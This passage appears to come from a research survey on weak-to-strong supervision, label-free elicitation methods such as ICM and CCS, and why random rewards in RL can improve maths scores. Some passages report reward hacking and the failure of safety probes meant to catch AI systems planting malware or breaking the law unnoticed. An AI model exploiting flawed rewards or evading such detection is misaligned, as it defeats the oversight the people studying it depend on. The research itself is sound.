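Negative coherence is the number of bits needed to write down all the answers, using the model to compress them. Answers that follow a pattern the model has learned take few bits, while a list of unrelated mistakes takes many. Choosing coherent answers is therefore a form of regularization, which means favouring simple explanations of the data over complicated ones that might fit by accident.

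The theory gives a bound for the case where some gold labels are available. Suppose there are $N$ of them, drawn at random. With probability $1-\delta$, the accuracy of any set of answers on those $N$ questions differs from its accuracy on all the questions by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi(\pi) + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 gold labels and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 11 percentage points for a set of answers that takes 10 bits to encode, and about 32 points for one that takes 100 bits. The bound is loose, but it shows why answers that are easier to compress are less likely to look good by luck.

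How useful this is depends on the model that measures the bits. Qiu and colleagues prove that a lower limit on accuracy is highest when the model is as close as possible to the process that generated the true answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the best approximation of that process available in practice. They caution that the result concerns unlikely worst cases, and they haven't experimentally compared coherence with other kinds of regularization.

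The label-free case has weaker support. The claim that a method can achieve nearly the same thing without gold labels, by maximizing coherence alone, is a conjecture backed by a heuristic argument. The argument assumes that pretraining already included many examples relevant to the task. The same reasoning suggests that false answers could also be coherent if the pretraining text repeats a false belief often enough. Qiu and colleagues think the model's other knowledge would rule out most such cases, but they leave open whether it always picks out the truth.

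Their small experiment also shows that more coherence isn't always better. They applied a coherence-seeking algorithm to 100 GSM8K problems with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and repeated this with 100 random samples. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The average of each run's best round was 45.9%, so many runs had passed their peak by the end, although picking the best of 40 rounds also raises that average by chance. In early trials, some runs settled on narrow sets of coherent but wrong answers, much like the collapse in the attempted ICM replication. The researchers reduced this by drawing half the new answers from the original prompt. Part of the gain was real, since accuracy also rose on separate test questions, from about 30% to 40%.

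### The ceiling rises with more gold data

The 91–99% shares all depend on how good the gold-label model is. That model trained on about 2,000 examples, but GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets to about 30,000 examples, finetuning on gold labels improved by about 10 percentage points. The label-free methods improved less, and in most cases not at all. Some fell to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data.

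The researchers' explanation is that a small finetuning run mostly elicits what the model can already do, while a large one also teaches it something new. A model's own labels can reorganise its knowledge, but they can't correct errors it makes consistently. Gold labels can correct those errors, and 30,000 of them provide many more corrections than 2,000. The result for Claude 4 Sonnet fits this explanation, since training on human labels overtook ICM when the number of human labels rose from 512 to 5,000.

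The difference may also arise because a model that trains on its own labels can reinforce its mistakes and then produce worse labels in the next round. Generating all the labels once, before training, prevented the collapse, but scores on large datasets were still no better than on small ones. The procedure therefore caused the collapse, while the lack of improvement is better evidence that these methods had already drawn out all the latent capability they could. The study did not test ICM itself on the larger datasets.

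The choice of ceiling can change the conclusion even if the label-free result stays the same. Suppose a model scores 50% zero-shot and 74% after training on its own labels. If training on 2,000 gold labels brings it to 75%, the label-free method has recovered 96% of the gap. If training on 30,000 brings it to 85%, the method has recovered 69%. The first figure is more relevant to elicitation, because the model has had less chance to learn something new from the smaller gold set. The higher ceiling leaves more room to measure what the model might learn from weak labels.

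A published PGR depends partly on how much gold data was used to train the strong ceiling. If the dataset was small, the ceiling may reflect little more than elicitation, and a high PGR is then easy to reach with or without a weak supervisor. Adding gold data lowers the PGR by raising the ceiling, even if the student stays the same. It therefore helps to repeat the comparison with two or more training-set sizes. If the student keeps improving with more weak labels while the label-free control stays flat, the labels are probably adding something the model can't supply itself.

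### Where label-free methods fail

The datasets in these studies were unusually favourable to label-free training because right and wrong answers were about equally common, every question had a definite answer, and correctness was the most prominent feature. Canavan and colleagues, including several researchers from the ICM follow-up, removed each of these advantages in turn. They tested bootstrapped prompting, CCS, the principal-component method and several combinations of probes. They also tested easy-to-hard probes, which are trained on gold labels for a simple task, such as judging whether one number is larger than another, and then applied to a harder task.

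In the first test, they gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of GSM8K solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a distracting feature to one chosen at random. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer as the chosen solution. In another, the chosen solution had extra exclamation marks and other punctuation. In a third, its verbs were in the past or future tense. The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the added punctuation, and within 2 points with the tense changes. The researchers think a person's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or grammar, so label-free methods are more likely to pick it up.

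They also used real features of existing text, and found that describing the task in the prompt was often not enough to direct a method to the right feature. LIAR is a collection of political statements labelled for both factual accuracy and political leaning, with no correlation between the two. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method mostly predicted its political leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except combinations of many principal-component probes still predicted political leaning better than accuracy. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods detected toxicity at least about as well as explicitness.

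For the second test, the researchers changed the proportion of correct answers in the training set. This matters for safety work because the events people want to detect, such as an AI system planting malicious code, may be rare. CCS and the principal-component method both subtract averages. If every statement in the training set is correct, this step should remove the difference between truth and falsehood along with the difference between the two answer words. Both methods did significantly worse when all the GSM8K solutions were correct. But when all the solutions were wrong, they did as well as on a balanced set or better, which the researchers found surprising.

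The results were worse on a more realistic task. Each example was a sequence of ten computer commands, either harmless or part of an attempt to download and run malware. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were harmless, no label-free method scored above 0.75 AUROC. The easy-to-hard probe reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B. The imbalance didn't affect it, because it never trained on the command sequences. With the 8B model, the probe reached only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 on balanced data.

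The third test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no objectively right answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and uncertain about the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this by comparing how widely the truth scores were spread in the two groups:

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(X)}$$

$G$ is the set of scores on the maths solutions, and $X$ is an equal mixture of the maths and opinion scores. Relative confidence is 50% if the maths and opinion scores have the same distribution, and 100% if the opinions all receive the same neutral score, at the average of the maths scores. Some methods achieved an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths, but all of the label-free and easy-to-hard methods had a relative confidence below 60%, which means their scores were almost as confident on political opinions as on arithmetic.

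Combining label-free methods with easy gold labels, or averaging many probes, sometimes helped, but not reliably. The study didn't test finetuning or ICM. It also trained no students on weak labels, so it doesn't show that a weak supervisor would have done better. If the supervisor also believed the professor or judged statements by their politics, its labels could make the problem worse.

### Using label-free methods as controls

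Label-free methods can still be good controls despite these failures. If one matches a weak-label student on a benchmark, the weak labels weren't necessary to reach that score, even if the method would fail elsewhere. But the result doesn't justify dropping the supervisor on a different task, because a model that finds the right feature in a balanced set of maths solutions may follow someone's opinion in a set where opinions are more prominent.

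A poor label-free score is harder to interpret. In the professor experiment, the same model could judge many solutions correctly before the distraction was added, so the drop in its score afterward doesn't show that it lacked the knowledge. If a weak-label student did well with the distraction present, the labels might have taught it arithmetic or only indicated that the professor was irrelevant. A gold-label probe can help distinguish these possibilities.

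Researchers can avoid some of the problems in the ICM comparison with fairly little effort by checking the prompt's final characters, building consistency rules without consulting gold labels, and fixing the number of rounds in advance. If gold labels exist, the test set should include cases where correctness conflicts with another prominent feature.

Benchmarks can also be harder without being artificial. Wen and colleagues' study of AI agents included zero-shot prompting and a label-free method among its five baselines on chat, maths and coding tasks. Most baselines had a PGR of only about 0.2. One of the agents' later methods relied heavily on the strong model's zero-shot predictions. It worked on chat and maths but failed on code, where those predictions were much weaker.

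In actual use, there may be no gold labels to check for failures. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, applies ICM to moral judgements partly because correct answers are hard to establish there. This difficulty makes a label-free method attractive, but it also makes it hard to tell whether the method has found a moral principle or just the most common opinion in the training text. Canavan and colleagues warn of the same danger in detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. A method that had learned the wrong feature could give confident, consistent answers until it missed something serious.

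## Why can training on random labels or random rewards improve a model?

Training on random labels or random rewards can improve a model because training also changes how the model answers. The model may answer more consistently in the expected format, or more often use a method it already carries out well. The label-free methods in the previous section trained on the model's own predictions, which are often right. Random labels carry no information about the correct answers, so any gain must come from the training procedure, the questions, or what the model learned in pretraining. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and researchers disagree about what causes the gains and how large they really are.

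### Pure noise and noisy labels

The term "random labels" covers two very different cases: labels chosen entirely by coin toss, and gold labels with some flipped at random.

Suppose a yes-or-no task has equal numbers of each answer, and the labels are right 70% of the time. Each label then carries about 0.12 bits of information about the true answer, so 10,000 labels carry up to about 1,200 bits, while labels chosen by coin toss carry none. A student can average out independent mistakes. If nine similar questions have the same answer, there is about a 90% chance that most of their labels are right, and with 99 such questions this is almost certain. But if the supervisor misjudges all of them for the same reason, more labels only reinforce the mistake.

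Burns and colleagues tested how much the pattern of mistakes in the labels matters. They trained linear probes on one model's activations for the SciQ science questions, using some probes as supervisors and others as students. The supervisors could use only some of the features in the activations, while the students could use all of them and could therefore copy their supervisors exactly. These students hardly improved on their supervisors and repeated many of their mistakes. When the researchers instead flipped gold labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as the supervisors, the students did substantially better than their labels. The researchers also added random noise to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student trained on these labels came close to the supervisor's accuracy before the noise was added, so it had averaged out the random mistakes but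 not the supervisor's own.

Burns and colleagues also made several sets of labels for each language task, all with the real weak supervisor's error rate. The mistakes fell on random questions in one set, on the longest questions in another, and on the questions that the strong ceiling model had answered correctly with the most confidence in a third. PGR varied widely between the sets. Students often kept improving throughout training when the mistakes were random, but they soon learned and repeated the pattern when the mistakes fell on the longest questions. Burns and colleagues warn that random noise is an easy case and very unlike human supervisors' errors. A study that simulates a weak supervisor by flipping gold labels at random will therefore probably overstate how well weak supervision works.

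Few weak-to-strong studies have finetuned a student on purely random labels, and Burns and colleagues report no such run. The result would be hard to predict, since training on random labels can teach the answer format but can also damage abilities the model already had. Reinforcement learning offers better evidence, because several groups have trained the same models with both random and correct rewards.

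### Rewards for checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on questions whose answers a program can check. A common algorithm for it, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of responses to one question, often 16.
2. The program gives each response a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
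3. The algorithm turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, which measures how far it lies from the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

4. It makes the tokens in responses with a positive advantage more likely and those in responses with a negative advantage less likely.

Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 give advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. In a random-reward run, a coin toss replaces the check in step 2 and everything else stays the same.

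The difference between noisy and purely random labels applies to rewards too. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty reward programs. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that earn a reward and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that don't. If the mistakes are random, they scale the learning signal by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Flipping 40% of the rewards gives a $J$ of 0.2, so the reward signal is weak but still favors correct answers. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that the survey covers, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with rewards flipped on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, it learned nothing. The tolerance depends on the model, and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% flipped.

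Systematic errors can do far more harm than random ones. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, training with a checker that wrongly rewarded any response containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. But when a faulty checker rewarded the feature that triggered its errors only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than its frequency, much as Burns and colleagues found for labels.

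### The gains from random rewards

Lv and colleagues' run at 50% gave the result one would expect from rewards that carry no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Spurious Rewards*, where they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with five kinds of reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| Reward | Which responses earn it | Gain on MATH-500 |
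|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those with the right answer | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | Those with the model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 points |
| Incorrect | Those with a common but wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Random | Half of all responses, by coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Format | Those that put an answer in a box | 13.8 points |

The random reward produced 74% of the gain from the correct one, and it is the only reward in the table that ignores the response. The researchers needed gold answers to identify the wrong answers for the "incorrect" reward, and they suggest that many of those wrong answers came from largely correct reasoning.

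The gains depended heavily on the model. Random and incorrect rewards almost never improved Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. The two OLMo models gained significantly only from correct rewards. Results also varied between tests. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

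When most of a model's answers are right, random rewards and random penalties both fall mostly on right answers. The two effects cancel, so the high share of right answers among those rewarded doesn't explain why the model improves. Shao and colleagues looked instead at how the model solved problems. Before training, 65% of its solutions contained Python code, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. After training with random rewards, 95.6% of its solutions contained code.

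The researchers then made the untrained model start every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any change to its weights. That 15.0-point gain is about 70% of the gain from random rewards. The same sentence lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, as one would expect if Llama had never learned to reason well in code. Code can't be the whole explanation, because the first model gained just as much on MATH-500 from incorrect rewards when the researchers withheld them from any response with code. They mention that training might also encourage the model to repeat itself less.

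Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report in *MATH-Beyond* that existing base models solve nearly all of MATH-500 when given up to 1,024 attempts per question. Training can therefore raise the score a great deal just by making correct attempts more common.

### Were the starting scores too low?

A gain also looks larger if researchers underestimate the model's starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made this criticism in 2025 after examining seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. Most of the papers reported starting scores well below those in Qwen's own releases or in standardised tests. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did in a better evaluation. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu suspected that the low starting scores came from poor prompts, unsuitable sampling settings and programs that failed to recognise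 correct answers. They argued that reinforcement learning should at least beat few-shot prompting.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three other studies had found MATH-500 scores of 63.6%, 64.3% and 64.8%, about the same as the untrained model scored with the Python sentence. Measuring the trained models' scores from 64.3% changes the picture considerably:

| Starting score | Gain from random rewards | Gain from correct rewards | Random as a share of correct |
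|---|---|---|---|
| 49.4% | 21.4 points | 29.1 points | 74% |
| 64.3% | 6.5 points | 14.2 points | 46% |

But the second row mixes two evaluation methods. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, pointed out that a better evaluation might add 15 points to every model's score, trained or not, which would leave the gains unchanged. The critics agreed that all the models should get the same evaluation, but said that to their knowledge the papers had not released their trained weights. The commenter concluded that the papers provided too little evidence, not that they were wrong, and the critics' reply doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

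Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated the training and compared the scores directly. They found that Qwen's official chat template, which wraps fixed text around each question, sharply lowered the untrained model's accuracy because pretraining had not included that format. Much of the apparent gain from training came from the model adapting to the template. Training mostly raised its score to the level the untrained model had reached without the template.

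Starting scores can differ even more than this. Lv and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B began at 4.8% on MATH-500, while Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% for the same model. The gap between correct and random rewards, which is the part of the gain that depends on correct rewards, is less affected by these differences because it doesn't involve the starting score. It is 7.7 points in both rows of the table. An understated starting score inflates only the part of the gain that comes from the procedure.

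### Clipping in the training algorithm

One explanation for the remaining gain is clipping, which GRPO uses to limit large updates. When the algorithm updates a token's probability, it clips the ratio of the new value to the old one, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2. With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average while the ratio stays in this range. Above the range, clipping leaves a net downward push, and below it a net upward push. A token with a probability of 50% can leave the range in either direction, but a token at 85% would have to exceed 102% to rise above it, so on average only the upward push remains. Random rewards might therefore strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write, such as Python code.

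Shao and colleagues tested this by removing clipping in three ways. Over 650 steps, the runs without clipping didn't reproduce the gains or the increase in code. But runs with other random seeds sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* nonetheless attributes the effect to clipping. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues provide some support for this, finding that two simpler algorithms left performance flat under random rewards, while GRPO and a related algorithm could raise or lower it considerably. On a toy problem with no language model, GRPO also drifted towards options that were likely at the start.

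Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reached the opposite conclusion. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary learning signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This comparison is less convincing than it looks, because a consistent bias persists over many updates while the ordinary signal under random rewards averages out. Their experiments are more persuasive, because performance often improved without clipping and could decline with it. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps without clipping, before its training became unstable and the score fell sharply.

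Clipping therefore isn't necessary for a gain, though it may make one more likely in some set-ups. Chen and colleagues found that it makes the model's outputs more predictable, which helps if the model's most common answers are usually right. When they trained the same Qwen model on harder competition problems with clipping on, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

### Memorised test questions

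Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to contamination of Qwen's pretraining data with the test questions. They showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems, and Llama to 2.4%. On a recent version of LiveMathBench, Qwen completed none of the problems exactly and answered only 2.0% correctly from partial prompts.

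This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen much of MATH-500. To find out whether that explains the gains, the researchers generated arithmetic expressions at random, which no model could have memorised. They trained on 700 expressions and tested on 300, in separate runs with five and ten calculation steps. Because the answers had long decimals, the correct reward was larger the closer the model came:

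$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the right one and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains at five steps, which mostly disappeared at ten. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

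However, the experiment changed the type of training question as well as the contamination. It used long expressions instead of varied competition problems, so the model had less need for the skills that MATH-500 tests. Training on ordinary problems with random rewards and then testing on new problems of the same kind would better isolate the effect of contamination.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorisation inside the model. As training with incorrect rewards continued, Qwen assigned higher probability to the answers to MATH-500 problems but lower probability to the full text. Llama and OLMo assigned lower probability to both. The researchers traced the effect to Qwen's middle layers, where copying in activations from the trained model restored much of its accuracy. Scaling particular units there raised or lowered performance on contaminated questions.

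Yan and colleagues' evidence fits memorised answers, but they classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question that the model got right by learning a better format would also meet that test. They also saw a small improvement on LiveMathBench, and it came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They think this improvement probably came from formatting or latent capabilities, so even on their account memory doesn't explain every gain.

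### Stronger models and random rewards

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training questions. Their distilled Llama model improved, but the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't improve as much, even though it may have seen the same test questions as the larger version. They take this as evidence against contamination as the explanation, although they also report signs that the distilled model's base and teacher had both seen MATH-500.

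Their theory measures how much advantage the correct responses lose when coin tosses replace correct rewards. For a group of $G$ responses, of which $n_c$ are correct, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c(G - n_c)}{G}$$

With 16 responses, the average loss is 4 if 8 are correct, 3 if 12 are correct, and about 0.9 if 15 are correct. The variation around this average shrinks in the same way, which may explain why accurate models train more steadily.

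The formula explains improvement less well. With coin-toss rewards, the advantages of the correct responses sum to zero on average, however many there are. The loss is therefore the whole advantage that correct rewards would have given those responses, and a strong model loses less only because it had less to gain. The formula is also symmetrical, so a group with 4 correct responses loses as much as a group with 12. Chen and colleagues add that strong models lose more of the advantage through unrewarded right answers than through rewarded wrong ones, but this still describes only a smaller harm and does not explain why a model would improve.

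### Testing the model apart from its answers

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the model from the responses it trains on. They used checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 7B, which are copies saved at different points in its training. The main task was arithmetic word problems generated from templates, with 200 held out for testing. New problems make it harder for the model to recall a particular answer, although it may have seen the same kind of problem before.

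They began with a theorem about what random rewards can convey. Let $R_t$ be the reward at step $t$, $C_t$ whether the response is correct, $X_t$ the question and $H_t$ everything that has happened in training so far. If the rewards are independent coin tosses, then

$$I(R_t;\, C_t \mid H_t, X_t) = 0$$

which means that the reward gives no information about correctness. To prove a stronger result for the whole run, imagine training the model twice with the same random draws but two different answer checkers. Both runs start with the same model and question, so they produce the same response. The coin toss gives the same reward and the algorithm makes the same update. The models are still identical at the next step, and so on to the end. Changing which answers count as correct therefore can't change the trained model.

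The theorem covers only the training loop. If the researchers use gold labels to pick the best of eight runs, their choice can convey up to three bits about the right answers, and even one bit is enough to choose between an excellent model and a useless one. The model can also still learn from the questions and its own responses, so the theorem doesn't mean that it had the whole capability before training.

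Random updates average zero, so it may seem odd that they can change performance on average. For a smooth measure of behaviour $f$, Mao and colleagues give the expected change after one small update as approximately

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\text{tr}\left(\nabla^2 f \cdot C\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $C$ describes how the random updates vary, and $\nabla^2 f$ describes how $f$ curves as the weights change. If $f$ curves upward in the directions in which the updates vary, random steps raise it on average, and if it curves downward they lower it. The model and the questions determine both the curvature and the variation. Accuracy isn't smooth, so the formula is only a guide to why two models might respond differently to the same coin tosses.

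#### The same responses for two models

To test this, the researchers compared a checkpoint from the end of pretraining with a slightly later one, taken 5 billion tokens into "mid-training" on higher-quality and more task-focused text. Each checkpoint generated a set of responses, and both checkpoints then trained on each set with the same random rewards. The researchers ran each combination of checkpoint and response set 16 times.

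| Source of responses | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

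The later checkpoint gained more from either set of responses, even though both models saw the same rewarded mistakes and unrewarded right answers. Response quality therefore can't explain the difference between the models. It may still affect how much a model gains, because both models gained more on average from the later checkpoint's responses.

Mid-training included problems similar to the test, so the later checkpoint may already have been close to answering them well, though the experiment doesn't show what it still lacked. Training with a completely uninformative reward can sometimes raise a model's score from 13.5% to 80.0% on newly generated problems, a gain that is hard to explain by remembered answers.

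#### Instructions without questions

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the training questions with random tokens. Some prompts kept an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the final answer on a marked line. Others contained only random tokens. The researchers started from a checkpoint taken 50 billion tokens into mid-training, which scored 20.5% before this training, and ran each condition with 32 random seeds.

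With the instruction, the best run finished at 68.5%, although the model saw no real problems during this training. Without the instruction, every measurement stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction contained no answers, so the gain must have come from practising some behaviour that the instruction brought out.

That behaviour could be quite shallow. Responses were limited to 96 tokens, so a model that learned to write shorter solutions would finish more of them. Learning to stop after the answer could also help, because the scoring program sometimes took the last number in the response as the answer. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learned a better way of producing answers it could already find. Such a gain still matters for a control baseline, because weak labels could have produced it without teaching any arithmetic.

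#### Three stages of training

The researchers also trained 37 OLMo-2 checkpoints with correct rewards and with random ones, for 500 steps each. They describe three stages:

| Stage | Example checkpoint | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 34 billion tokens into pretraining | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Receptive | End of pretraining | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
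| Autodidactic (self-taught) | 5 billion tokens into mid-training | Large | 26.8 points |

Current accuracy is a poor guide to the stage. Two checkpoints that both scored 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55%, respectively, in their best runs with correct rewards. Mao and colleagues define a model's reachability as what it can attain with a given kind of training, information and budget. The average gain from random rewards is a lower bound on what the model can reach without being told which answers are correct.

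The third stage is much less stable than its name suggests. The average gain of 26.8 points came from eight runs. Four of them finished between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have ended, on average, within about six points of the starting score of 13.5%. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. A low starting score may also favour positive averages, since a model at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but gain up to 86.5. The low start can't be the whole cause, because the checkpoint at the end of pretraining started even lower and gained little.

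The stages came in a similar order for programming and for questions about invented facts, but the timing differed. After 462 billion tokens, training with correct rewards brought OLMo-2 to 97.5% on the invented facts but only 8.5% on arithmetic. A model's response to random rewards on one task is therefore weak evidence of how it will respond on another. A second model, SmolLM2, did not reach the third stage at any checkpoint tested.

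### When a random-reward run is informative

A random-reward run measures how much a particular training procedure improves a model without feedback about correctness. If the gain is reliable, that much improvement didn't require correct rewards. Comparing this run with one that uses weak rewards shows what the information in the weak rewards added. The right figure to compare is the average over all runs, because the best run, if chosen with gold labels, overstates what the procedure normally achieves.

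A failed run is harder to interpret. The early OLMo-2 checkpoint failed because it could hardly learn the task even from correct rewards. Shao and colleagues saw minimal gains from nearly every reward in models that had already been through reinforcement learning, perhaps because that training had brought out what they could do. In both cases, a run with correct rewards would show that the model had little room for improvement.

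The results at the end of pretraining are harder to interpret. Correct rewards added 79.5 points and random rewards only 4.3. The correct rewards may have taught the model to solve the problems, or they may have pointed it towards an ability it already had but that random updates seldom strengthened. We can't tell which from the small gain with random rewards, because a latent ability may need a little reliable information to bring it out.

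Whether random rewards improve a model also depends on chance. If only one run in eight succeeds, a set of five runs will contain no successes about half the time. A researcher who tries two or three seeds could easily conclude that random rewards do nothing, or publish a lucky success. Running more seeds and fixing the stopping point in advance make both mistakes less likely.

Random labels in ordinary finetuning may also have a different effect from random rewards. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on responses it wrote itself, so a random reward reinforces something it can already do. A random label can push it towards an answer it would never have given. The gains from random rewards in mathematics don't predict how a weak-to-strong student would score, so a weak-to-strong study needs its own random-label run.

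## Would a few correct labels do as well as many weak ones?

On many benchmarks, a few dozen to a few hundred correct labels do as well as thousands of weak ones. Weak labels compare better when a task has many classes, or when a correct label costs far more than a weak one.

This control finetunes the strong model on a small set of gold labels and no weak labels. A few gold labels can bring out an ability that random rewards fail to bring out. Because the control uses gold labels, a fair comparison has to count those used by both the control and the weak-supervision method. Many weak-supervision methods use gold labels, most often in a validation set for choosing training settings, and those labels could have been used for training instead.

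### Gold labels in the validation set

*Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on eight English datasets. Its weak labels came from simple rules rather than from a weaker model, which is an older kind of weak supervision. One rule for film reviews marks a review as positive if it contains "beautiful", "handsome" or "talented". A majority vote of such rules was right on 74% of the reviews.

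The researchers trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, with five methods. The simplest was finetuning on the weak labels. L2R and MLC use gold labels to reweight or correct the weak ones, while BOND and COSINE train the model partly on its own predictions. Each dataset came with a gold-labelled validation set of about 200 to 12,000 examples.

With these validation sets, all five methods beat the weak labels. But finetuning RoBERTa directly on the validation examples beat all five in almost every case. When the researchers validated with weak labels instead, the methods that could still run barely improved on the weak labels and did no better than with randomly chosen settings.

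Thousands of validation labels is a lot, so Zhu and colleagues also tried smaller numbers. COSINE, one of the best methods, used the gold labels for validation, while the control trained on the same number of gold labels.

| Task | Gold examples at which direct training caught up with COSINE |
|---|---|
| Text classification | About 10 per class on most datasets |
| Relations between two things named in a text | 10–20 per class |
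| Names in news text (CoNLL-03) | 50 sentences or fewer |
| Names in mixed text (OntoNotes) | About 400 sentences |

COSINE was ahead with fewer than five examples per class. But even on OntoNotes, 400 sentences is only 0.3% of the number of weakly labelled examples COSINE trained on.

This shows that validation is a wasteful use of gold labels, but weak labels might still add something to them. To find out, Zhu and colleagues trained models on the weak labels first and then on the gold ones. With 50 gold examples per class (or 500 sentences for the name tasks), this was less than 1% better than training on gold labels alone on six of the eight datasets. The gold labels also helped much less when more than 70% of them agreed with the weak labels, so they seem to help most where the weak supervisor is wrong.

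### Tasks with more classes

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) reply in *Stronger Than You Think* that these datasets were too easy. They reproduced the earlier result, finding that fewer than 200 gold labels matched weak and gold labels combined on four of six older datasets. Two harder tasks needed more than 1,000: sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types and sorting product reviews into 31 categories. On a third task, finding unfair clauses in terms of service, gold labels alone never matched the combination, but only 200 were available and over 90% of the sentences belonged to one class.

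The two studies' results differ less if we count labels per class. A thousand labels over 77 question types is about 13 per type, which is within the range that Zhu and colleagues found for several tasks. But the 31 product categories have at least 32 labels each, so the number of classes can't explain the whole difference.

Better weak labels also raise the number of gold labels needed to match them. In ChemProt, a dataset about relations between chemicals and proteins, the labeling rules were right only 55% of the time when they gave an answer. Zhang and colleagues revised the rules with help from a neuroscience student, which raised that figure to 63% and the number of gold labels needed from about 800 to about 1,600. Most of the benefit from the weak labels came with far fewer gold labels than that. With 100 gold labels, training on the weak labels before the gold ones raised accuracy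 from 50.4% to 62.5%, but with 803 it raised accuracy only from 77.3% to 77.8%.

Writing the rules also required gold labels. For the product reviews, the researchers looked through 250 correctly labelled examples to find useful patterns, but the control model trained only on the validation set. A full comparison would also train the control on those 250 examples, and perhaps on as many more as someone could have labelled in the time it took to write the rules.

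### Turning gold labels into weak ones

Some methods use a few gold labels to produce the weak labels automatically. *AutoWS-Bench-101* (Roberts, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested three such methods, and a variant of one of them, on ten datasets that included images, text, heart recordings and malware. Each method received 100 gold labels per dataset. The controls included a logistic regression classifier fitted to the same 100 labels and zero-shot CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with descriptions.

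The logistic regression did best on seven of the ten datasets, counting each method's best result across up to four ways of representing the data. On YouTube comments it reached 89.2%, while the best automatic method reached 78.4%. The automatic methods did better on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where one that built on CLIP's output reached 78.9%, compared with 69.9% for zero-shot CLIP and 68.6% for the logistic regression.

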